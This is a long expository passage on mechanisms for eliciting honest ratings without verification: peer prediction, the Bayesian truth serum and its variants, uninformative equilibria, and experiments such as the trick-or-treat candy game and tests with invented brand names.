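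The optimistic rater keeps reporting h even after a bad experience, however many published reviews she reads. Her odds of H (its probability divided by that of L) start at 9, and everyone else's start at 1. A good experience multiplies the odds by 0.85/0.45, about 1.9, and a bad one by 0.15/0.55, about 0.27. Her odds after a bad experience are therefore about 2.5, while those of an ordinary buyer after a good one are 1.9. Published reviews multiply everyone's odds by the same factor, so she remains more hopeful about the product than a satisfied ordinary buyer.

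If the payer asks only for h or l and doesn't know which buyers are optimists, no payment table can get honest reports from both optimistic and ordinary buyers, even one that uses many peer reports. For any table, a buyer's expected gain from saying h instead of l is an average of the gain if the type is H and the gain if it is L, weighted by her probabilities for the two types. For ordinary buyers to report honestly, this average must be positive for a satisfied one, who gives H a probability of 0.65, and negative for a disappointed one, who gives it 0.21. The average therefore rises with the probability of H, so it is also positive at 0.71, the optimistic rater's probability after a bad experience, and she expects to gain by saying h.

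So the payer has to find out her prior. Miller and colleagues propose letting raters report their private information, including their prior, alongside their signal. If the payer knows that the optimistic rater started from 0.9, he uses a prediction of 0.73 if she reports l and 0.83 if she reports h. After a bad experience, she then expects a score of −0.58 if she reports honestly and −0.61 if she lies.

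The buyer should state her prior before she tries the product, because afterwards she can choose a false prior to offset a false report. A disappointed ordinary buyer could claim that she had given H a probability of only 0.13 and then had a good experience. The payer would compute the same 0.54 for the peer and pay her the same as for the truth, so any outside reason to praise the product, however small, would lead her to lie. In an example of Jurca and Faltings, a buyer who gains a little from praising a product doubles her total payoff with a false prior and a false report. They doubt that asking beforehand is practical, because an intermediary between buyer and seller has to collect the priors, the buyer has to wait for the product, and stating probabilities is more work than saying "good" or "bad".

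Jurca and Faltings's alternative is to design payments that tolerate small errors in the prior. The cheapest payments leave no margin for such errors. In their example, the payer puts the chance of a good product at 0.80, and buyers gain something worth 5% of the price if they falsely praise it. A buyer who puts the chance at 0.82 and has a bad experience expects 0.087 from lying and 0.082 from honesty. Jurca and Faltings therefore look for the cheapest table under which honesty is best for every prior within some distance of the payer's, for example 0.05. A larger distance requires higher payments. They argue that most buyers will have read the same published reviews as the payer, so their priors won't be far off. That may be reasonable for a popular camera, but it doesn't help with the optimistic rater.

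Raters can also differ in taste. Some are harsher than others, and a fan of action films may dislike nearly every romantic comedy. Miller and colleagues propose that the payer model types of rater as well as types of product, and estimate both from past ratings, as recommender systems already do. A reviewer who knows something extra about her peer is harder to deal with. An economist on a panel with computer scientists may have a good idea of what they will think of a proposal, and she will be tempted to report that instead of her own view. Miller and colleagues suggest asking for separate ratings from the standpoint of each discipline, so that she can report what she knows about the others separately from her own view.

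The method requires the payer to know the prior and how the respondents update it, which Lehmann thinks is unlikely in most real applications.

### When everybody says "good"

When the prior is common and the payer knows it, honesty is an equilibrium, but so is everyone saying h regardless of experience. If the peer is sure to say h, a buyer gets −0.34 for saying h and −0.62 for saying l, so even a disappointed buyer says h. Each buyer then gets −0.34, more than the average of −0.63 when all are honest. Everyone saying l is also an uninformative equilibrium, but it gives each buyer only −0.77.

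Jurca and Faltings (2009), in *Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful*, explain why a payer who uses a single peer report can't stop buyers from earning more by all giving the same answer. For honesty to be best whichever signal a buyer gets, h or l, saying h has to pay more than saying l when the peer says h, and less when the peer says l. So if everyone always gives the same answer, no buyer gains by changing hers. And since matching the peer always pays more than not matching, the highest payment is for agreeing on h or for agreeing on l. Buyers who always give that answer collect it every time, while honest buyers sometimes disagree and earn less.

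Buyers can also randomize their reports. Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett (2016), in *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal*, list every equilibrium for two signals and find between seven and nine. The running example has seven under the logarithmic rule. In one of them, satisfied buyers say h and disappointed buyers say h about one time in five, which earns everyone −0.59 on average. This is also more than they earn by reporting honestly, and the payer would find the strategy hard to detect.

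If the payments add up to zero, as in the scheme where buyers fund one another, buyers make no extra profit when everyone says h. But everyone saying h is still an equilibrium, and buyers who always say h avoid the effort of trying the product.

The payer can do better by comparing each report with several others. Jurca and Faltings's scheme pays most when all but one of the peers agree with the buyer, because honest reports on a good product should include the occasional complaint. This takes at least four buyers. In the running example, with three peers each, a buyer who says h could get 1 euro if exactly two peers say h, and one who says l could get 1.40 euros if exactly one peer says h. A buyer who is the only dissenter also gets a cent. If the others are honest, a satisfied buyer expects 0.33 euros from h and 0.25 from l, and a disappointed one expects 0.47 from l and 0.33 from h. If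 everybody else always says h, a buyer gets nothing for saying h and a cent for saying l, so she prefers to say l.

This removes every equilibrium in which all four buyers follow the same deterministic dishonest rule. But if each buyer ignores her experience and says h with probability 0.58, nobody gains by changing alone, and everyone averages about 0.43 euros, against 0.38 for honesty. Jurca and Faltings ignore such equilibria because they think people are unlikely to play them. Buyers can also follow different rules in equilibrium. If three always say h and the fourth always says l, the three get a euro each, the fourth gets a cent, and nobody gains by changing alone. The buyers would have to agree on who says l, and probably compensate her. Jurca and Faltings note that no payments can enforce honesty if all the agents can collude and pay one another, because the group will choose whichever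 reports bring in the most money.

A payer can also let the uninformative equilibria exist but make them pay less than honesty, which costs less than eliminating them. In an example from Jurca and Faltings, customers rate a plumber, and honesty must pay at least a dollar more than lying. Leaving aside reporting rules that involve chance, it costs about 1.82 dollars per honest report to make honesty the only equilibrium in which all customers follow the same rule, and about 1.30 dollars to make it the best-paid one.

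Kong and colleagues do this in two stages. First they choose payments under which honesty earns more than any other equilibrium in which reports depend on signals. Applied to the running example, one of their tables pays 0.59 euros if both buyers say h, 1 euro if both say l and nothing otherwise. Honest buyers then average 0.437 euros, compared with 0.426 in the next-best equilibria of this kind. But buyers who both always say l get 1 euro each. Kong and colleagues therefore add a fine in the second stage for any buyer whose peers all gave the same answer. She can't affect what her peers say, so the fine doesn't change her best report. Buyers who have agreed on one answer pay it every time, while honest buyers pay it only when all their peers happen to have had the same experience.

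With 22 buyers and a fine of 0.60 euros, always saying l earns 0.40 euros and honest reporting earns about 0.427. The next-best equilibrium, in which satisfied buyers sometimes say l, earns only about a tenth of a cent less than honesty, a difference no buyer would notice. The fine also works only if there are enough buyers, because honest buyers in a small group would often agree by chance. Kong and colleagues calculate that 30 buyers are enough for a product that pleases between 50% and 90% of its buyers, with every rate in that range equally likely.

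### Trick or treat

People may not find these equilibria in practice. According to *Trick or Treat* (Gao, Mao and colleagues, 2014), Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser had argued that people would still settle on honesty, since they can't easily communicate and many dislike lying. Gao and colleagues tested this with almost 2,000 workers from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

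The players took the role of children trick-or-treating on Halloween night. Each house gave out M&M's or gummy bears, and was equally likely to be type A, which gave out M&M's 20% of the time, or type B, which gave them out 70% of the time. Each player secretly received one candy, and a clown asked what it was and paid according to a table that the players could see. They knew how common each candy was in each type of house and had to pass a quiz on the rules. The same three or four people played together for 20 or 30 rounds. They couldn't talk, but after each round they saw a summary of the others' claims. Each player earned one dollar for taking part plus their average payment per round, which could range from $0.10 to $1.50.

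In the first version, two players who both claimed M&M's got 1.50 dollars each, and two who both claimed gummy bears got 1.20. If the claims differed, the one who said M&M's got 0.10 and the other got 0.30. The second version paid 1.50 for any agreement and 0.10 for any disagreement. Paying only for agreement does support honesty here, since a child with either candy thinks that another child probably got the same. The third and fourth versions used four players and followed Jurca and Faltings's advice. In the third, having all players make the same claim was no longer an equilibrium. In the fourth, it was still an equilibrium but paid only 0.15.

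| Version | Expected payment if all are honest | Actual average payment | Games that settled on fixed claims | Games that settled on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. M&M's pay most | 0.91 | 1.13 | 46% all M&M's | 5% |
| 2. Equal pay for agreement | 0.98 | 1.05 | 36% all gummy bears | under 4% |
| 3. No equilibrium with all claims alike | 0.90 | 0.87 | under 5% | none |
| 4. Identical claims pay little | 0.50 | 0.57 | under 2% | none |

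Players in the first version found the best-paid equilibrium without communicating. A third of them claimed M&M's from the start, and another third switched to it during the game. In the second version, nothing similar guided them, and about a third began by being honest. But gummy bears came up 55% of the time, so honest claims leaned that way, and players said in the exit survey that they had coordinated on gummy bears once they noticed.

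The schemes designed to prevent this did so, but they didn't produce honesty. In the third version, more than half the players used a strategy close to tossing a coin, perhaps because they couldn't make sense of the table. Only 20% of players in the third version and 16% in the fourth were honest throughout.

Gao and colleagues also ran a version without peer prediction, in which people played alone for a flat 0.90 per round. Two thirds reported honestly in every round. They had no reason to lie, and reporting the candy was easiest.

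The experiment is good evidence that people don't naturally converge on honesty when they can see the payments and learn from each other. It is weaker evidence that a flat fee is better in general, because the children already had the candy and honesty took no effort. Gao and colleagues say that peer prediction may be better suited to cases where honest answers take much more work than strategic ones. For example, a flat fee gives a referee no reason to read the paper, and the children had no comparable work to do.

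The setup also made coordination easy. Lehmann points out that players had many rounds to learn how to game the payments, which a payer could avoid in practice. Gao and colleagues suggest shuffling the groups after every round. The flat-fee players were alone and never saw anyone else's claims, so some of the difference may come from playing with others rather than from the payments. Kong and colleagues add that nobody told the players about the honest equilibrium, whereas a real surveyor would want to.

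## The Bayesian truth serum: asking for an answer and a forecast of others' answers

The peer-prediction method requires the payer to know the buyers' prior. In 2004 Drazen Prelec, an economist and psychologist at MIT, published a scheme in *Science* called the Bayesian truth serum, which gets the missing information from the buyers. It asks each buyer whether her experience was good or bad, and what share of the other buyers will say "good". The buyers must still have a common prior, but the payer doesn't need to know it.

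A payer who doesn't know the prior has to ask for the forecast too. If the common prior may be 0.5 or 0.9, no payment table based only on the answers h and l makes honesty best in both cases, for the same reason that no table works for both ordinary buyers and the optimistic rater. Radanovic and Faltings (2013) proved the general result in *A Robust Bayesian Truth Serum for Non-Binary Signals*, showing that no payment rule that uses only the answers can make honesty an equilibrium for every common prior.

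### The two scores

Write $\bar x_k$ for the share of buyers who give answer $k$, and $\bar y_k$ for the geometric mean of everyone's forecasts of that share. (To get a geometric mean, the payer averages the logarithms of the forecasts and converts the result back.) A buyer who answers $k$ and forecasts the shares $y_1, \dots, y_m$ for the $m$ possible answers receives

$$\underbrace{\ln\frac{\bar x_k}{\bar y_k}}_{\text{information score}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_{j=1}^{m} \bar x_j \ln\frac{y_j}{\bar x_j}}_{\text{prediction score}}.$$

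The information score is positive if her answer is more common than the buyers forecast, and negative if it is less common. The prediction score is zero for a perfect forecast and negative for any other. It applies the logarithmic rule to the other buyers' answers, so in a large population she does best to state the share she expects. For h, that share is 0.71 after a good experience and 0.54 after a bad one.

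The information scores average $\sum_k \bar x_k \ln(\bar x_k/\bar y_k)$ over all buyers, and the prediction scores average the negative of that. The payments therefore sum to zero, so the buyers as a group can't earn more by all saying "good". Without the prediction score, they could all say "good", forecast that hardly anyone would, and each collect a large payment.

### Why the surprisingly common answer is the honest one

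The disappointed buyer expects 46% of the others to say l. She knows that the other disappointed buyers also forecast 46% for l but that satisfied buyers forecast only 29%, so the average forecast must be below 46%, and she expects l to be more common than forecast. She expects 54% to say h, but the others forecast either 54% or 71%, so she expects h to be less common than forecast. By the same reasoning, a satisfied buyer expects h to be more common than forecast.

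The method only works if people treat their own experience as evidence about other people's. *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) cites a 1977 experiment in which researchers asked students to walk around campus wearing a sign that said "Repent". Students who agreed expected more of the other students to agree than those who refused did. Psychologists first called this a "false consensus" bias, but Robyn Dawes later argued that it can be rational, since a person's own reaction is a sample of one.

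Suppose that the population is large and everyone is honest. If the product is of type H, 85% of buyers say h and forecast 0.71 for h, while the other 15% forecast 0.54. The geometric mean of the forecasts is about 0.68, so the information score for h is $\ln(0.85/0.68) \approx 0.22$.

| | If the type is H | If the type is L |
|---|---|---|
| Share who say h | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for h | 0.68 | 0.61 |
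| Information score for h | +0.220 | −0.302 |
| Share who say l | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| Geometric mean of forecasts for l | 0.31 | 0.37 |
| Information score for l | −0.725 | +0.384 |

The disappointed buyer gives H a probability of 0.214. By saying l she expects

$$0.214 \times (-0.725) + 0.786 \times 0.384 \approx +0.15,$$

and by saying h she expects

$$0.214 \times 0.220 + 0.786 \times (-0.302) \approx -0.19.$$

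A satisfied buyer expects +0.04 for h and −0.34 for l. Both do best to be honest.

The proof for any number of signals uses the logarithmic scoring rule again. The information score for answer $k$ is the average, over all the other buyers, of $\ln(\bar x_k/y_k)$, where $y_k$ is that buyer's forecast for $k$. Take one honest peer who observed $j$, so that her forecast for $k$ is $P(k \mid j)$. If the true type is $t$, the share of buyers who say $k$ is $P(k \mid t)$. Since signals are independent given the type, Bayes' rule gives

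$$\frac{P(k\mid t)}{P(k\mid j)} = \frac{P(t\mid j,k)}{P(t\mid j)}.$$

Against this peer, a buyer who answers $k$ earns the logarithm of $P(t \mid j, k)$, the probability that someone who had seen both $j$ and $k$ would give to the true type $t$, minus a term that her answer doesn't affect. Her answer therefore selects a forecast of the type, and she receives that forecast's logarithmic score. If she observed $s$ and learned that the peer had observed $j$, her own probability for each type $t$ would be $P(t \mid j, s)$. The logarithmic rule is strictly proper, so she does best to select the forecast that matches this belief by answering $s$. The same holds for every $j$.

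For example, a disappointed buyer who learned that her peer was satisfied would give H a probability of 0.34. Reporting l earns her the score for a forecast of 0.34, and reporting h earns her the score for a forecast of 0.78. The payer does not need to observe the type, because the actual shares depend on it.

Honesty is only an equilibrium here, as in the peer-prediction method. Each buyer has to believe that the others answer honestly and make sensible forecasts.

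### The optimistic rater again

After her bad experience, the optimistic rater gives H a probability of 0.71. Facing a large population of buyers whose prior is 0.5, she expects the following information scores.

| Buyer | Her probability for H | Expected score for saying h | Expected score for saying l |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, saw h | 0.65 | +0.04 | −0.34 |
| Ordinary, saw l | 0.21 | −0.19 | +0.15 |
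| Optimistic, saw l | 0.71 | +0.07 | −0.40 |

She says h. She would give H a probability of 0.82 if she learned that a peer was satisfied, and 0.40 if she learned that the peer was disappointed. In these two cases, saying l earns her the scores for forecasts of 0.34 and 0.07, while saying h earns her the scores for forecasts of 0.78 and 0.34, which are much closer to what she believes.

This buyer misreports because her prior differs from the others'. If every buyer had a prior of 0.9, a disappointed buyer would expect +0.12 for reporting l and −0.13 for reporting h, so she would be honest. With peer prediction, the payer would have to know that prior to get the same result. But the Bayesian truth serum handles a single buyer who differs from the rest no better than peer prediction does. When the others have a prior of 0.5, she reports honestly if her own is between about 0.28 and 0.73, compared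 with 0.29 to 0.74 under peer prediction.

Her forecast doesn't give her away either. She forecasts 0.73 for h, which looks normal because a satisfied buyer forecasts 0.71. If she said l, the payer could see from her forecast that something was wrong, because under a common prior all buyers who give the same answer should make the same forecast. A payer can therefore easily check the common prior assumption, but Lehmann found no study that reported doing so. Weaver and Prelec concede that forecasts vary considerably among people who give the same answer.

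### Groups of three

The calculations so far assumed that the actual shares reveal the type and that one buyer's report doesn't change them. Neither is true in a small group. Witkowski and Parkes give an example with three agents. The good state has a prior of 0.7 and produces a good signal (h) 80% of the time, compared with 10% in the bad state. An agent with a good signal expects a total of −0.45 if she is honest and +0.30 if she claims a bad signal. The payer has only one other report from which to estimate each "actual share", and adjusts the estimate to avoid zeros. If that report is h, the estimated share is two thirds. This is below the forecast of 0.76, so h looks less common than forecast even though the only report used in the estimate was h.

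The required group size depends on the prior, which the payer doesn't know. The logarithms are also a problem, because a single buyer who forecasts that nobody will say l makes the geometric mean for l zero and the information score for l infinite.

Witkowski and Parkes therefore designed a version for yes-or-no signals that works with three or more agents. The payer still asks for an answer and a forecast, and calculates the first buyer's payment in four steps.

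1. Take the second buyer's forecast for h.
2. Move it up if the first buyer said h, and down by the same amount if she said l. The amount is the distance from the forecast to 0 or to 1, whichever is shorter.
3. Score the resulting number by the quadratic rule against the third buyer's answer.
4. Add the quadratic score of the first buyer's own forecast against the third buyer's answer.

As the quadratic rule favours whichever number is nearer to her belief, a disappointed first buyer faces this choice.

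| Second buyer's forecast for h | Number if she says h | Number if she says l | What she would believe about the third buyer if she knew the second buyer's signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.59 |
| 0.54 | 1.00 | 0.07 | 0.48 |

In both rows, the number for l is nearer to her belief, and lying lowers her payment by 0.13 on average. This always happens because the second buyer's forecast falls between the two beliefs that the first buyer could hold after learning the second buyer's signal, so an honest answer moves the number towards her belief, and the shift is symmetric. The payments are always between 0 and 2, so nobody owes money. But the optimistic rater would believe 0.78 in the first row and 0.61 in the second. Both are nearer to 1.00, so she says h and expects to gain 0.09.

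Radanovic and Faltings extended this to questions with more than two answers. They link each agent to one peer. If the two give the same answer, the agent's answer earns one divided by the peer's forecast for that answer, and otherwise it earns nothing. The agent also gets a strictly proper score for her own forecast. In the running example, a match on l pays 1/0.46, or about 2.15 euros, and a match on h pays 1.41. A disappointed buyer expects exactly 1 euro from saying l and 0.75 from saying h.

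An honest answer earns 1 on average, because the probability an agent gives to a match equals the forecast a matching peer would make. A false answer earns less if agents who observed a signal think a peer is more likely to have observed it than agents who observed a different signal think. Radanovic and Faltings call this the self-predicting condition. The condition holds for buyers who experience the same product, and is weaker than requiring each agent to think her own signal is the most common. In their example, an agent who observes 0 gives her peer a 30% chance of having seen 0 and a 40% chance of having seen 1, but she expects to earn 1 by reporting 0 and 0.67 by reporting 1.

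Some condition of this kind is unavoidable, because they prove that with three or more possible answers, no scheme that scores the answer and the forecast separately can make honesty an equilibrium for every way agents might update their beliefs. Their scheme also doesn't help with the optimistic rater, who expects 0.57 from l and 1.03 from h.

Choice-matching, which Cvitanić, Prelec, Riley and Tereick proposed, does away with the surprising-frequency formula. According to Lehmann, each respondent gets a weighted average of the score for her own forecast and the average score of everyone who gave the same answer as she did. A disappointed buyer who forecasts 0.54 wants to join the group whose forecasts she trusts, so she says l. (The optimistic rater forecasts 0.73 and would rather join the people who said h.)

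The payer can replace the forecast with another checkable question, provided that respondents believe answers to it are correlated with answers to the main question. Zawojska and Krawczyk asked residents of Warsaw what they would pay for solar panels, and grouped them by their answers. The checkable question was how much of a sum of money they would give to reforestation. In a separate survey, only 54% of participants expected people who would pay more for solar panels to give more for reforestation, and 25% expected the opposite.

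### Which payment formulas can work

In a large population of honest buyers, each buyer's total payment equals the logarithm of the probability she gave to the true type, plus an amount that is the same for everyone. If the product in the running example is of type H, satisfied buyers get 0.17 and disappointed buyers get −0.95. The difference, 1.12, is the logarithm of 0.65/0.21. So the payer can rank buyers by the probability they gave to the true type without learning what that type is.

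Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues (2019), in *Incentive Compatible Surveys via Posterior Probabilities*, asked which other payment formulas make honesty an equilibrium for every common prior when there are infinitely many respondents. They consider formulas under which, when everyone is honest, a respondent's payment depends only on how common each signal is and on the probabilities that she and the others gave to the true state. They prove that any such formula pays more to respondents who gave the true state a higher probability.

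The payment must be logarithmic under two further conditions. There must be at least three possible states, and the payments must be smooth in such a way that a third group's beliefs don't affect how the pay gap between two groups responds to changes in those two groups' beliefs. This resembles an older result for a single forecaster. With more than two outcomes, the logarithmic rule is the only strictly proper rule that depends solely on the probability she gave to the outcome that occurred.

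Without the further conditions, Cvitanić and colleagues can construct a different formula by adding fourth-power terms to a large multiple of the logarithm. A payer who only wants honest answers, and doesn't care about ranking people, has many more options, including the schemes for small groups. The theorem doesn't cover those schemes because their payments don't have the required form. Cvitanić and colleagues also show that with a finite number of respondents, no scheme of the form they study can have payments that add up to zero.

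In *Bayesian Truth Serum and Information Theory*, Cvitanić, Prelec and colleagues derive Prelec's formula another way, from seven axioms. They imagine that every pair of respondents fights duels for points, and the axioms govern how the points pass between them. One axiom requires that points add when probabilities multiply, which leads to the logarithm. The derivation doesn't involve honesty, so it supports the formula as a measure of how well informed a respondent is.

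The formula doesn't guarantee that people will play the honest equilibrium. Cvitanić and colleagues find that every strict equilibrium is either honest or honest with the answers swapped. In the running example, all satisfied buyers could say l and all disappointed buyers h, and adjust their forecasts to match. They would earn the same as honest buyers, and the payer would take each answer to mean its opposite.

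### Invented brands and real donations

To test the scheme, researchers need questions where they can detect lying. Weaver and Prelec showed participants lists of brands, historical names and scientific terms, and asked which ones they recognized and how many other people would recognize each. A third of the items were made up, such as "Michail Stoika", so anyone who claimed to recognize them was lying, careless or mistaken.

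In the first experiment, 133 people on two university campuses went through 72 items. Some learned that a method recently published in *Science* would score their answers and reward honesty, and that the top third would get $25 each. The instructions only asked the others to be honest, and a random third of them got $25 each. Half of each group also got 10 cents for every item they claimed to recognize. The second experiment tested 117 people online with 60 items. It paid either $1.50 per point of information score or a flat 25 cents per item, and raised the bonus for claiming to know an item to 25 cents. This time, participants saw what they had earned after each item, and those in the truth-serum groups also saw what the other answer would have paid.

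| Share of invented items that participants claimed to know | No truth serum | No truth serum, bonus for claims | Truth serum | Truth serum, bonus for claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 20% | 42% | 14% | 14% |
| Second experiment | 24% | 55% | 13% | 16% |

The truth serum nearly eliminated the effect of the bonus. People in the truth-serum group claimed to know nearly the same number of real items as those in the groups with neither the serum nor the bonus, so the serum didn't just make everyone say no. Some invented items fooled people in every group. In the second experiment, more than half of the truth-serum group claimed to know "interjunction", presumably because they were thinking of "interjection".

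Weaver and Prelec then compared the scheme with an oath. Seventy people in a laboratory got 15 cents for every item they claimed to know. Those who had signed a promise to tell the truth claimed to know 52% of the invented items, while those scored with the truth serum claimed to know 21%.

Their last experiment had no invented items. They asked 114 people to vote on giving $4 each to the National Endowment for the Arts, a US government agency. When the vote was real, 44% were in favour. When it was hypothetical, 76% were, and support is often higher when no money will be collected. With truth-serum payments for the hypothetical vote, 47% were in favour, close to the real result.

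Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when they also held votes on donations, this time among students. Averaged over their two causes, support was 40% when the money was real and 81% when it was hypothetical, according to Lehmann. The truth serum lowered hypothetical support only to 66%, about as much as warning students that people tend to exaggerate in such surveys. The serum affected only women and inexperienced participants.

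John, Loewenstein and Prelec (2012) asked psychologists whether they had engaged in ten questionable research practices. They told one group that the truth serum rewards truthful answers, and paid the rewards to charity to keep respondents anonymous. This group admitted to slightly more than a group without the incentive. It is plausible that more admissions mean more honesty, but this is unproven because nobody knows the true rates. Lehmann also points to an inconsistency in the survey, which asked how many colleagues who had used a practice would admit it, even though the payments make honesty the best strategy only if everyone else is honest.

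Schoenegger tried the scheme on philosophical questions, where the payer can't look up the answer either. Compared with a fixed payment, it significantly changed the answers to four of the seven questions. A follow-up by Schoenegger and Verheyen (2022) with different questions found no effect.

### The payment or the promise?

In nearly all these experiments, the researchers told participants that honesty would earn them the most but didn't explain the formula. Weaver and Prelec told participants that "people who tell the truth score higher overall". Lehmann calls this the intimidation method, and argues that the experiments test only whether people believe the assurance. A payer could make the same claim and then pay at random.

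The details of the experiments mostly support Lehmann. In Weaver and Prelec's first experiment, participants saw no scores until they had finished, so they can't have learned anything from the payments. In the vote on arts funding, the formula gave a higher score to the "wrong" answer, a vote in favour. Among people who had not received the training given to another group, those who voted in favour scored +0.35 and those against −0.10, because participants had underestimated how many would be in favour. The assurance still brought the hypothetical vote close to the real one.

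Frank and colleagues (2017) asked people online to flip coins and roll dice and report the results, and paid more for heads and for high numbers. Telling participants that an algorithm from MIT would score their truthfulness reduced cheating. Showing them their scores after each report added little. Stochastic relevance fails here because everyone knows how often a fair coin lands heads, so a person's own flip tells her nothing new about anyone else's. The assurance thus reduced cheating even though Prelec's payments gave participants no incentive to be honest.

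Weaver and Prelec's third experiment left out the assurance. They told 27 people from the same online panel as before only that their pay would depend on their own answers and on those of earlier participants. They didn't ask for forecasts, and they reused the payments for each answer from the truth-serum group in the second experiment. After each item, participants saw how much each answer paid.

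Over the whole survey, these people claimed to know 19% of the invented items, compared with 24% in the earlier flat-fee group and 13% in the group with the assurance. But they improved as they went along, and on the last fifteen items they made fewer false claims than either comparison group, although only the difference from the flat-fee group was statistically significant. Lehmann accepts this as evidence for the payment rule itself.

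This evidence is fairly thin. The group was small, and Weaver and Prelec compared it with groups from another experiment. More importantly, the participants weren't playing Prelec's game, because their payments were fixed in advance, based on the answers of people who had received the assurance and mostly answered honestly. They learned that claiming to know unfamiliar names costs money.

If a group isn't given the assurance, whether its payments reward honesty seems to depend on how tempting it is to lie. Weaver and Prelec calculated what the formula would have paid the groups in the first experiment who had not been told about it. Among people without a bonus, claiming to know an invented item would have scored −0.70 and denying it +0.21. Among people with the bonus, claiming would have scored +0.23 and denying +0.08. When enough people exaggerate, the formula can reward exaggeration, and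 feedback would then teach people to lie, as it did in Gao and colleagues' candy game.

Lehmann thinks the assurance is effective but has doubts about its ethics, because honesty earns the most only if the others are honest and the assumptions about beliefs hold. Respondents who find out that the claim isn't quite true may stop trusting researchers. The optimistic rater illustrates the problem. If she trusts the assurance, she says l, and the payer gets an honest answer that the payments alone wouldn't have produced. By her own beliefs, this costs her about 0.47, but if the ordinary buyers' prior is right, she gains about 0.34 by being honest. The payer knows neither prior, so can't tell her whether honesty will pay her more.

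## Peer prediction when agents have different priors

The peer-prediction method and the Bayesian truth serum both lead the optimistic rater to lie, because both compare her with buyers who started from a different prior. A strictly proper rule can get an honest forecast from a rater with any prior, so the payer might ask her only what she now expects of the next buyer and deduce her experience from the answer.

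That deduction fails because a good experience under one prior can lead to the same forecast as a bad experience under another. For the same reason, a buyer can hide a false report behind a false prior under the peer-prediction method. A buyer who forecasts 0.54 may have given type H a prior of 0.5 and had a bad experience, or a prior of 0.126 and had a good one. Either way, she now gives H a probability of 0.214. In the running example, every forecast between 0.45 and 0.85 is ambiguous in this way.

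Miller and colleagues suggested estimating the prior from past ratings. In *Peer Prediction without a Common Prior* (2012), Witkowski and Parkes objected that this is circular. If past buyers rated honestly without being paid to, the payer doesn't need a scheme, and if they didn't, their ratings won't give the right prior. Even a correct estimate wouldn't help with buyers who disagree with it.

### What no scheme can do

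Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, proved that no scheme can work whatever the agents believe without using any knowledge of them. Suppose one buyer can tell a genuine camera from a fake and the others learn nothing from using it. The others' reports can't vary with the truth, so whatever report pays the expert best when the camera is genuine also pays her best when it is a fake, and she never has a strict incentive to reveal the difference. They prove this for agents with a common prior and note that it extends to agents without one.

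A result in *Elicitability and Knowledge-Free Elicitation with Peer Prediction* (Zhang and Chen, 2014) implies that knowing the common prior wouldn't help the payer in this example. If two signals leave an agent with the same beliefs about everyone else's signals, any report that is best after one is also best after the other. Stochastic relevance is therefore necessary for any scheme to elicit signals.

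Zhang and Chen's version of the condition is slightly weaker than Miller and colleagues'. Suppose Ann and Bea each toss a fair coin and Cleo learns only whether the two coins match. Ann learns nothing from her toss about Bea's signal alone or Cleo's alone, but she does learn which combinations of the two are possible. A payer who knows the prior can therefore score Ann's report as a forecast of the other two reports together. Zhang and Chen prove that this scoring works whenever their condition holds.

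They also have a scheme for a payer who doesn't know the prior. Each buyer reports her experience, the payer shows the report to a second buyer, and the second buyer forecasts what the remaining buyers reported. The first buyer earns the score of that forecast, so she wants the second buyer to be well informed. This works for three or more buyers and any number of answers, under a slightly stronger version of stochastic relevance. But it still assumes a common prior. Without one, the optimistic rater thinks an honest report of l would make the second buyer's forecast too pessimistic, so she reports h.

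Paying agents for agreement requires no assumptions, but it elicits limited information. In the ESP Game, which has labelled over a hundred million images, two players see the same picture and score when they type the same word. Waggoner and Chen prove that such schemes can elicit the best answer according to the players' common knowledge. In Lehmann's example, a player who recognises an Iberian lynx does better to type "lynx" than "Iberian lynx".

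So a scheme for people with different priors has to rule out some beliefs. Witkowski and Parkes rule out very few.

### Asking before and after

A buyer whose belief fell from 0.65 to 0.54 must have been disappointed, though we could not infer this from 0.54 alone. Witkowski and Parkes build their basic scheme on this inference.

1. Before the product arrives, the buyer states the probability that another buyer will have a good experience.
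2. She tries the product.
3. She states the probability again, and it has to differ from the first number.
4. The payer records h if her number went up and l if it went down.
5. The payer scores both of her numbers by a strictly proper rule against the experience recorded for another buyer, and adds the two scores.

The proof has two parts. The first is that an honest forecast always moves in the right direction. Write $q$ for the unknown share of buyers whom the product pleases. Before trying the product, the buyer has some mean $p$ and variance $v$ for $q$. Bayes' rule gives her forecast after each experience:

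$$p(h) = \frac{E[q^2]}{E[q]} = p + \frac{v}{p}, \qquad p(l) = p - \frac{v}{1-p}.$$

As long as she isn't already sure of $q$, the variance is positive, so h raises her forecast and l lowers it, whatever her prior.

The second part is that honest forecasts maximize a buyer's expected payment. If the other buyer is honest, the payer records that buyer's true experience, which the first buyer's reports can't change. The first buyer is then forecasting that experience twice under a strictly proper rule, and the experience the payer infers from her own forecasts doesn't affect her payment.

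The optimistic rater says 0.81 before trying the product and 0.73 after her bad experience. Because her number fell, the payer correctly records l, even though 0.73 is higher than the 0.71 of a satisfied ordinary buyer. Under the quadratic rule she gets about 1.89 euros if the other buyer was happy and 0.81 if not.

The payer has to ask for the first forecast before the buyer tries what she bought. If the payer asked for both numbers at the end, an ordinary disappointed buyer would do best to give 0.54 as her "earlier" forecast too, since that is what she now believes. Witkowski and Parkes think the timing is easy to get right in many cases. A travel site can ask when the guest books and again after the stay, and a journal can ask a referee who has seen only the abstract. It isn't possible in a survey about last week, because the respondents have already had the experience.

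Anything else she learns between the two questions also changes her forecast. Suppose an ordinary buyer reads three good reviews while waiting for the parcel and believes them. Even after a bad experience, her forecast rises from 0.65 to 0.71, so the payer records h.

The incentive is also rather weak. A disappointed ordinary buyer who wants to praise the product only has to raise her second number just above 0.65, which costs her about 1.3 cents on average. A false report under the peer-prediction method with the same quadratic rule costs about 3 cents. For the optimistic rater, the cost is about half a cent.

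### What the buyers have to believe

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium normally requires each agent to have beliefs about what the others believe. Here a buyer may have no beliefs about the others' priors. Witkowski and Parkes therefore use an ex post subjective equilibrium. Each buyer's strategy must be best by her own beliefs when the others follow their equilibrium strategies, whatever priors the others have.

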